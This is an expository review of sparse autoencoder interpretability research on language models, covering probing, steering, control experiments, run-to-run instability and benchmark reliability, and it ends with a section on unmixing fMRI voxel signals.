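In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the output of its middle layer. They report that many latents respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that OpenAI obtained similar results with GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and another group released Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the later research uses these two collections because training SAEs for a large model is expensive.

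By 2026 researchers were using SAEs for many purposes. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of language processing, including work on grammar, document retrieval, reasoning and speech. One system removes the latents for language identity so that a search finds documents in any language, while others strengthen such latents to make a model answer in a chosen language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs to study how a multilingual model settles on a language for its output. SAEs are attractive partly because only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of latents are active at any point, so a researcher can inspect all the active ones. But the study assumes, as a working hypothesis, that each latent has roughly one meaning.

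Bereska and colleagues use SAEs to estimate how many features a layer holds. They add up each latent's values over many inputs, divide by the total for all latents to get its share p, and calculate

effective number of features = e^H, where H = −(sum of p × ln p)

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 features. With shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, they count as about 3.4, because the first latent has half the total. Dividing this count by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer in toy networks. In an ordinary network, the result depends on the SAE as well as the layer. For example, if an SAE splits one feature evenly into a hundred latents, that feature counts as a hundred.

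### Do latents overlap less than units?

Most early comparisons of latents and units relied on people or language models to judge what each one meant. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues used labelled text instead in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026). They compared the units in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B with the latents of four Gemma Scope SAEs on five datasets, each with 4 to 14 categories such as parts of speech or news topics. Two of the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and two had about 65,000. The figures below for a single SAE come from the sparser one of each size. They repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

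Their first measure takes the 80 units with the highest mean response to each category:

overlap = number of units on every category's list / number of units on at least one list

With two categories whose lists shared 40 units, the overlap would be 40/120, or 33%. For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own units and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

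Chance doesn't explain these figures, because four random lists of 80 would share almost no entries. But a high mean response doesn't show that a unit distinguishes one category from another. One latent, for example, has values between roughly 400 and 560 for articles about world news, sport, business and science. A latent like that can easily be on every list, whatever it represents. The measure therefore counts constant background activity as polysemanticity, for latents as well as for units.

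The second measure compares the full distributions of a unit's responses. It uses entropy, which is higher the more widely the responses are spread out:

separability² = (entropy of all categories pooled − average entropy within a category) / log₂(number of categories)

The score is 0 if a unit's responses have the same distribution for every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The averages for Gemma were:

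| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Types of encyclopedia article | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own units | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The latents score higher throughout, but a unit can have separable responses and still have more than one meaning. The invented unit that equals 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car scores a perfect 1 if every photograph shows either one clear cat or one clear car, because its responses are then always 0.8 or 0.6. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that a unit that responds to several concepts in clearly different ranges may still count as monosemantic. Such a unit is polysemantic by the usual definition, and the measure is closer to a test of whether concepts can be read from a unit's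 response.

Part of the gain may also come from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any latent that is active for only one category. A latent that is active on a single sentence in the dataset would therefore score 1 without representing anything about the category. Sparse latents are much more likely to benefit from this rule than units that respond to every input. Among SAEs of the same size, the sparser ones had higher scores, which fits both explanations.

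### Removing a concept

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether latents make it easier to remove one concept from a model without damaging others. Their method reduces a response according to how typical it is of the target concept:

new response = response × (1 − probability that the response came from the target concept)

If a latent's value is three times as common for nouns as for verbs, and these are the only two categories, the probability for "noun" is 0.75 and the method keeps a quarter of the value. It leaves extreme values alone because there are too few of them for a reliable estimate. For comparison, they also simply set the responses of the most active units or latents to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the others:

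| | Model's own units | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reduction, parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Partial reduction, news topics | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Partial reduction, named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Setting to zero, parts of speech | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Setting to zero, news topics | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Setting to zero, named entities | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Partially reducing responses worked better on latents than on units in 38 of 40 comparisons across SAEs, datasets and two measures. Setting responses to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. Setting latents to zero was useless for parts of speech because accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on both the target category and the others. If each of those latents had represented one part of speech, removing the target's latents should have lowered accuracy mainly on the target.

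In DeepSeek-R1, partial reduction was again more selective on latents for four of the five datasets. But applying it to latents raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by between 1.3 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.27 when applied to the model's own units. The paper's discussion doesn't mention this larger increase. In Gemma, the increases were similar for latents and units.

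Such a rise need not come from removing the concept. An SAE never reconstructs a layer perfectly, so switching to its reconstruction changes the responses even if nobody edits a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latents to the original responses:

new responses = old responses + dictionary × (new latent values − old latent values)

Suppose a unit's response is 1, the SAE reconstructs it as 0.9, and turning down one latent lowers the reconstruction by 0.3. Replacing the response with the edited reconstruction gives 0.6, a change of 0.4, of which 0.1 is reconstruction error. The formula gives 0.7, so the response changes only by the 0.3 that comes from turning down the latent.

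### Changing the output by an unused route

Even a clean edit can change the output without showing how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues described such a case in 2024. To illustrate it, suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for photographs of cats and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Unit 2 is 0 on every real photograph, but a value above 0.3 would make the network output "cat".

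A researcher tests the direction that weights both units equally, (0.71, 0.71), by copying the value along it from a cat picture to a dog picture. The cat picture's responses are (1, 0), so its value is 0.71, while the dog picture's value is 0. Copying adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5), to the dog picture's responses. Unit 2 is now at 0.5, and the network answers "cat". The direction predicts cats, and changing the value along it produces the right answer, yet the network must recognise cats in some other way on real photographs.

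This objection applies less to the Arabic latent, because Bricken and colleagues also removed its ordinary activity on real text and found that predictions got worse. In the two-unit example, removing the direction's activity from cat pictures in the same way would lower unit 2 to −0.5, which would change nothing if the network responds only when that unit is above 0.3.

In a feature circuit, certain latents in one layer are claimed to affect certain latents in a later layer, which in turn affect the output. This is a stronger claim than one based on a single edit. Marks and colleagues built such circuits and included the reconstruction error as a separate part, to see how much of an effect the latents failed to capture. Estimates of how strongly one latent influences another help researchers choose which connections to study, but confirming a connection requires changing the first latent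 and measuring the second.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists a few cases in which sparse autoencoders helped with a practical problem. Marks and colleagues used a circuit to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text). This worked better than other methods when labelled examples were scarce. However, Farrell and colleagues found changing latents less effective than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge about biological weapons.

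### Latents against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading data than one that reads every unit. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

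For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this approach with five methods that took the model's own responses as input, ranging from ordinary logistic regression to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the methods. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever type had more attempts. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because validation data are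 noisy, so a slightly worse method is sometimes chosen.

They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have suited SAEs:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested the probes on a different kind of text, for example in another language or with cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

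SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the first three settings. In the fourth, which covered eight tasks, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

The probes failed on new kinds of text partly because some of their latents were irrelevant. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the AUC on new text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, recognising politicians, the paper concludes that the probe needed all eight, but it also states that pruning raised the AUC by 0.077. These statements contradict each other, so one must be a mistake.

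How SAEs compare with ordinary probes depends heavily on which probe is used. Another group had found that SAE classifiers did better than probes on Gemma, but those probes read only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens, most of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to do better.

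*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar result on a safety problem. The team trained probes to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and SAE probes did worse, although the team had expected probes on a few latents to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training data. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research because of this and parallel work.

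These experiments compare ways of reading a feature, but they don't show that the latents are wrong. An ordinary probe can use everything in the layer's responses, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and can combine weak signals from hundreds of units. An SAE sets most weak signals to zero. Consistent with this, the SAE probes did better when more latents were active and when the probe was given more of them, but dictionary size made little difference.

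### Steering

SAE latents have also done badly against simple methods in steering, where researchers add a direction to a layer's responses to change what the model writes. The simplest direction is the mean difference for the desired property. In the CLaS-Bench benchmark, the task was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the mean difference in the model's own responses scored 84.5, while the mean difference in latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

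AxBench, a benchmark published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, covered many more concepts in Gemma 2 models and used a language model to judge the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that changed its units' responses. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts. SAE latents were not competitive at either task.

Part of the problem may be how people choose latents. They usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but steering depends on how its direction changes the output, which can be different from what the description suggests. Bal's toy network contained a latent that was never active for a feature but could still steer it. Fereidouni and colleagues cite several studies that steered models effectively after selecting latents more carefully. However, that selection often uses labelled examples, which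 are also enough to calculate a mean difference.

### Known and unknown features

Defenders of SAEs reply that detection and steering are the wrong tests. Both start with a concept that someone has already named, whereas an SAE is meant to suggest features that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and the experiments on probes and steering don't contradict it.

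In the one-layer model, for example, the SAE had a main base64 latent and another that responded only to single digits within base64 text. The second latent reflects a quirk in how the model's tokenizer splits such strings, which helps the model predict what comes next. A researcher could easily train a probe for this feature, but would first have to suspect that it exists.

The reply still needs evidence, because there are other ways to find unexpected features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested two tasks close to discovery: finding accidental patterns that a probe relies on and finding faulty labels in a dataset. SAE latents helped with both, but simple methods without an SAE did about as well. Single units are another option, since Arora and colleagues found that explanations in terms of units were as short as those in terms of latents. A fair test of discovery would give people the same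 amount of time with latents, with units and with the raw text, and count how many of the features they proposed held up on new data.

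## Controls, repeat runs and tests of the scores

Most of the evidence that an SAE has found features in a language model consists of scores for how well someone can describe its latents, how well a few of them predict a label, and how precisely changing them edits the output. To interpret such a score, we need to know what score an SAE with little chance of finding the right features would get, and how much the result changes when researchers repeat the training or the test.

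### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues followed their test on planted features with one on real language models. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents for every dimension of the layer. They also trained three kinds of control, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

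- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random. Training can still adjust the encoder, and so change which inputs activate each latent.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random. Training adjusts only the directions and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.

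The interpretability score measures how well GPT-4o-mini's description of a latent predicts which of 100 texts activate it. Sparse probing uses only the best latent for each label, such as a person's profession. The RAVEL benchmark tests causal editing by copying the values of some latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris. The RAVEL score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

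These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on the middle layer of Gemma:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their findings by comparing the controls with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the control scores come from different controls, and no single control equals the trained SAE on all three tests. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 apparently also comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose interpretability score is 0.88 in the main text.

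In the causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the targeted fact but preserves all the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. In Llama and the later Gemma layer, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a control whose edits did nothing would score almost as high. One control on Llama had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing.

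The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that matches the trained SAE on causal editing, but its directions aren't really random. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these directions have almost no chance of reaching a given feature's direction while staying within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started, but a direction can be useful without coming that close. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

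"Match" also overstates how well the controls did in most of the other comparisons. Over three runs each, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

Still, the controls score close enough to trained SAEs to weaken claims that an SAE has *identified* feature directions. The frozen decoder's directions are random, but its best latents predict labels almost as well as those of a trained SAE. Sparse probing and the interpretability score use only a latent's activity, which depends on the encoder, so they cannot reveal a wrong decoder direction. The features may still be *readable* from the latents, but the frozen encoder shows that this can be partly luck,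 since some of its 73,728 random weighted sums will correlate with almost any label.

TopK SAEs recovered planted features best. Korznikov and colleagues found the same in a further test on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with hierarchies and correlations. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and at most 0.44 for the other designs. On Gemma, however, the controls scored close to the trained TopK SAE too, so the usual scores do not reflect its advantage on artificial data.

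### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control is to randomise the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on a network with random weights can still produce latents with plausible automatic descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with an untrained copy of GPT-2, where SAE latents could also get high interpretability scores.

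A likely reason is that an untrained network still passes on information about its input. Each word starts as a different list of random numbers, and the random layers scramble these lists without erasing them. A latent could therefore respond only to the word "whale" and get an excellent description, even though the network has learned nothing about whales. The word really can be read from the layer, but this control weakens the inference that an interpretable latent represents a feature the network has learned to use.

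### Two runs, different latents

If an SAE finds the one correct dictionary, training it again from different random starting values should produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M by training two SAEs of about 33,000 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

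An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other, making the average cosine as high as possible. It ran once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is demanding because the closest of 33,000 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction.

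Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia and found that only 42% of the latents were shared. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short pieces of longer words. A clear description therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

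The limited overlap between the features learned in repeat runs weakens the claim that the directions are identified, but it has two possible explanations. The layer may allow many equally good dictionaries, or it may have a single set of features too large for one SAE, so that each run learns a different part of it. Larger SAEs overlapped less, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, because larger samples from a fixed set should overlap more. But overlap could still fall as SAEs grow if every run learns the common features first and then learns some of an enormous number of rare ones.

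Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they start from the same values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained with the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions were still close to their starting values early in training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, against a final value of 0.86. Two SAEs with the same seed could therefore have similar directions partly because they started with the same ones.

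### More data and longer training

Longer training increased the overlap in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at how much data an SAE needs before its latents settle down. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

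| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared with reference | ReLU, shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched. Good reconstruction can therefore come long before an SAE's directions stop changing.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each response pattern only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million tokens are enough for about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. Unless they repeated data or changed the batch size, the runs with less data also had far fewer training steps.

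The runs probably shared their starting values as well. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With at least 16,000 latents, this would be extremely unlikely if the starting values were independent. One of these, latent 2782, responded to the word "average" in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other, with a mean cosine below 0.2, so the match may reflect little besides the shared starting values. The study also does not compare two independent runs with 500 million tokens, so we cannot tell how close 29% is to the maximum one could expect.

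Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence that longer training alone won't make SAEs learn the same latents in every run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent in that run had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

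The SAE's design mattered more. With an L1 penalty and a ReLU, under 1% of latents were unstable, but the explained variance was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.89 for TopK. Stability doesn't prove that the directions are correct, because training could produce the same wrong directions in every run.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents often result from different runs representing the same region of the layer's space with different directions, rather than from noise or failures.

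An experiment with artificial features in 32 dimensions showed how some latents could fail to reappear when training is repeated. Of the 100 features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every training run and closely matched the true directions, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs can use different directions in the same plane, as they can for an angle stored as a sine and a cosine.

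In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions were concentrated in similar subspaces from run to run, so the subspace from one run described the unstable directions of another almost as well as those of its own run. But by a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions spread over about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, so knowing the subspace is far less informative than knowing a feature's direction. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial example doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

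Unstable latents seem to matter less individually. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to contain the word "substring" (39%, compared with 11% for stable ones) and less likely to contain "phrase" (4%, compared with 32%).

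These results make seed dependence less of a concern for someone studying a common and stable latent. Someone studying a rare latent would still have to check first whether it appears in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, initialized new SAEs with those that reappeared most often, and trained the new SAEs briefly. These SAEs reconstructed the layer about as well as ordinary ones.

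### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even latents that appear in every run do not always correspond to single features. One common problem is *splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for French text, while a larger SAE has separate latents for French recipes and French news reports. The many latents for "the" in the one-layer language model may be another case.

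Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce *absorption*, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The L latent may be inactive on "lion" because the lion latent's direction already includes the first-letter information. Someone who used the L latent as a detector would then miss the word, so absorption weakens the claim that a feature is readable from its own latent. It also complicates tests of whether the model uses a feature, because setting the L latent to zero would leave the model's information about the first letter of "lion" unchanged.

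Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described *hedging* in 2025. It affects SAEs that are too small to give correlated features their own latents. Suppose an SAE has a latent for cats but none for sofas, and half of the cat photos also show a sofa. The two feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and both features have a value of 1 when present. If the latent adds only the cat direction, the squared error is 0 without a sofa and 1 with one, or 0.5 on average. If it adds the cat direction plus half the sofa direction, the error is always 0.25. Training therefore mixes some of the sofa direction into the latent, although the latent's cosine with the true cat direction is still 0.89. Steering with this latent would add some of the sofa feature along with the cat feature.

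A larger dictionary reduces hedging but gives the SAE more room for splitting and absorption. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no size in between gives the correct units, and that small SAEs don't just find a subset of the latents in large ones. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, they showed that latents change with the size of the dictionary and that latents from different dictionaries can be merged. Merging a small SAE with a large one would add nothing if the small one were just an incomplete version of the large one.

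They also trained a second SAE on the latents' directions, which broke many latents down into more specific parts. A latent for golden retrievers, for instance, might be a sum of directions for dogs and for a golden colour. This doesn't establish that the parts are the real features, since they also depend on the second SAE's size and sparsity. Splitting, hedging and the lack of common units all weaken the claim that an SAE has identified *the* features of a layer. Its latents may still usefully describe what the layer represents, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them that way.

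### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Researchers trying to fix these problems need to know whether a new SAE is better than an old one. Many rely on SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined these tests.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed of the test. From the variation, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score in a single run each before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

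| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

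The gap of 0.03 in sparse probing between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is smaller than 0.035, so one run of each would not have established it. The 113-dataset version of the test, which builds on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, is much less noisy.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) have more serious problems. For SCR, a researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, and then removes the latents linked to gender. The score measures how much of the probe's bias this removes. For TPP, the researcher removes the latents linked to one category, such as one profession, and checks whether the probe for that category loses more accuracy than the probes for other categories.

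Chanin tested SAEs at 28 points during training. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued. When it removed 10, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. These falls don't prove that the tests are wrong, since training could make some latents worse, for example through absorption. Stronger evidence comes from SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. When many latents were removed from these SAEs, their SCR scores were negatively correlated with how well they had recovered the features. Chanin advises against using either test.

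Both tests also measure how removing latents affects a probe rather than the language model's output. So even a reliable score would show only that information is separable in the latents, not that the model uses it.

The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds, and scored them on 34 measures. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven measures: four of reconstruction, two versions of probing on 113 datasets, and RAVEL. With one-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to luck. This weakens comparisons between SAE designs more than any claim about a particular latent.

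### Controlling false discoveries

Luck is also a problem when researchers search a large dictionary for latents related to a label. With 32,768 latents and a test that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones, about 1,600 would appear to be related to anything. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. It works as follows:

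1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but contain no additional information about the label.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all the latents and copies together.
3. For each latent, calculate W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|.
4. Select every latent for which W is at least t.

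A latent that adds no information is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one of the same size. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The method should keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents with t = 0.158. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less.

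The guarantee holds only if the copies follow the same distribution as the real latents. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but a typical latent is exactly zero on most inputs and positive on a few. The 10% figure is therefore an approximation of unknown accuracy.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the tested latents carry no information about sentiment. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false positives but not false negatives. It also tests whether a latent adds information *beyond all the others*. If two latents detected the word "awful" equally well, neither would add anything to the other, and both could fail the test. He also interprets latents with a strongly negative W as misleading, although chance alone should produce some negative values.

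Knockoffs test only whether a feature is readable, and "real" in the paper's title means associated with the label. They can weaken a claim that a particular latent predicts sentiment, but a latent that passes the test may still have the wrong direction or have no effect on the model's output.

### Latents that carry most of the activity

An average over latents can also hide a problem if a few of them account for much of the activity. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed weighting each latent by its dominance, which is its share of the total activity on an input:

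dominance = latent's value / sum of all latents' values

If 90% of an SAE's latents are perfectly clear (scoring 1) and the other 10% are meaningless (scoring 0), the ordinary average score is 0.9. But if the meaningless latents make up half of the activity, the average weighted by activity is 0.5. Someone using these latents to explain a particular output would be unable to explain half of the activity.

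Real SAEs are also uneven in this way, but less extremely. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input in the median SAE, and for over 30% in some. They report that the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others, meaning that several had nearly the same direction.

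In GPT-2, sparser SAEs had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates features or mainly suppresses the weaker latents. The smaller number of active latents may itself explain some of the pattern. If ten latents are active on every input, they make up 3% of the active latents when 320 are active, but 31% when 32 are.

This is compatible with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose stable latents were both more active and easier to interpret than unstable ones. They compared two broad groups, in which the average latent was active on less than half a percent of tokens. Zhang and Wang are concerned with the few most frequently active latents, which can be unclear even if common latents are usually clearer than rare ones.

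The finding weakens the claim that an SAE has identified separate features in the part of the layer's activity that matters most for reconstruction. High activity also doesn't show that the model uses a latent, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation.

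## Separating mixed responses in brain recordings

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network separately, but brain scans cannot record every neuron separately. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. This averaging happens physically, during the measurement itself. A voxel in which half of the neurons respond to speech and the other half to music gives the same signal as one in which every neuron responds half as strongly to both. No analysis of that voxel alone can distinguish the two cases, and both are possible because single neurons often have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to more than one feature.

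However, different voxels usually contain the same populations of neurons in different proportions, so researchers can separate the populations' responses by analysing thousands of voxels together.

### One equation with many solutions

The usual model describes each voxel as a weighted sum of a few components:

voxel's response to a sound = sum over components of (component's response to the sound × component's weight in the voxel)

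A component is a pattern of responses that many voxels share, and it may reflect one population of neurons. The model is D ≈ RW, where D holds the measured response of every voxel to every sound, R holds the components' responses to each sound, and W holds their weights in each voxel. This is the same kind of sum as h = Wf, with a component's responses corresponding to a feature's values and its weights across the voxels corresponding to the feature's direction. If there are far more voxels than components, there are enough dimensions for all the components, but recovering them is still difficult because many different pairs of R and W give the same D.

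Suppose every voxel mixes a speech component and a music component. A voxel whose response is 0.8 × speech + 0.2 × music can also be written as 0.5 × (speech + music) + 0.3 × (speech − music). Every other voxel can be rewritten using the same sum and difference, so choosing between the two pairs of components requires a further assumption.

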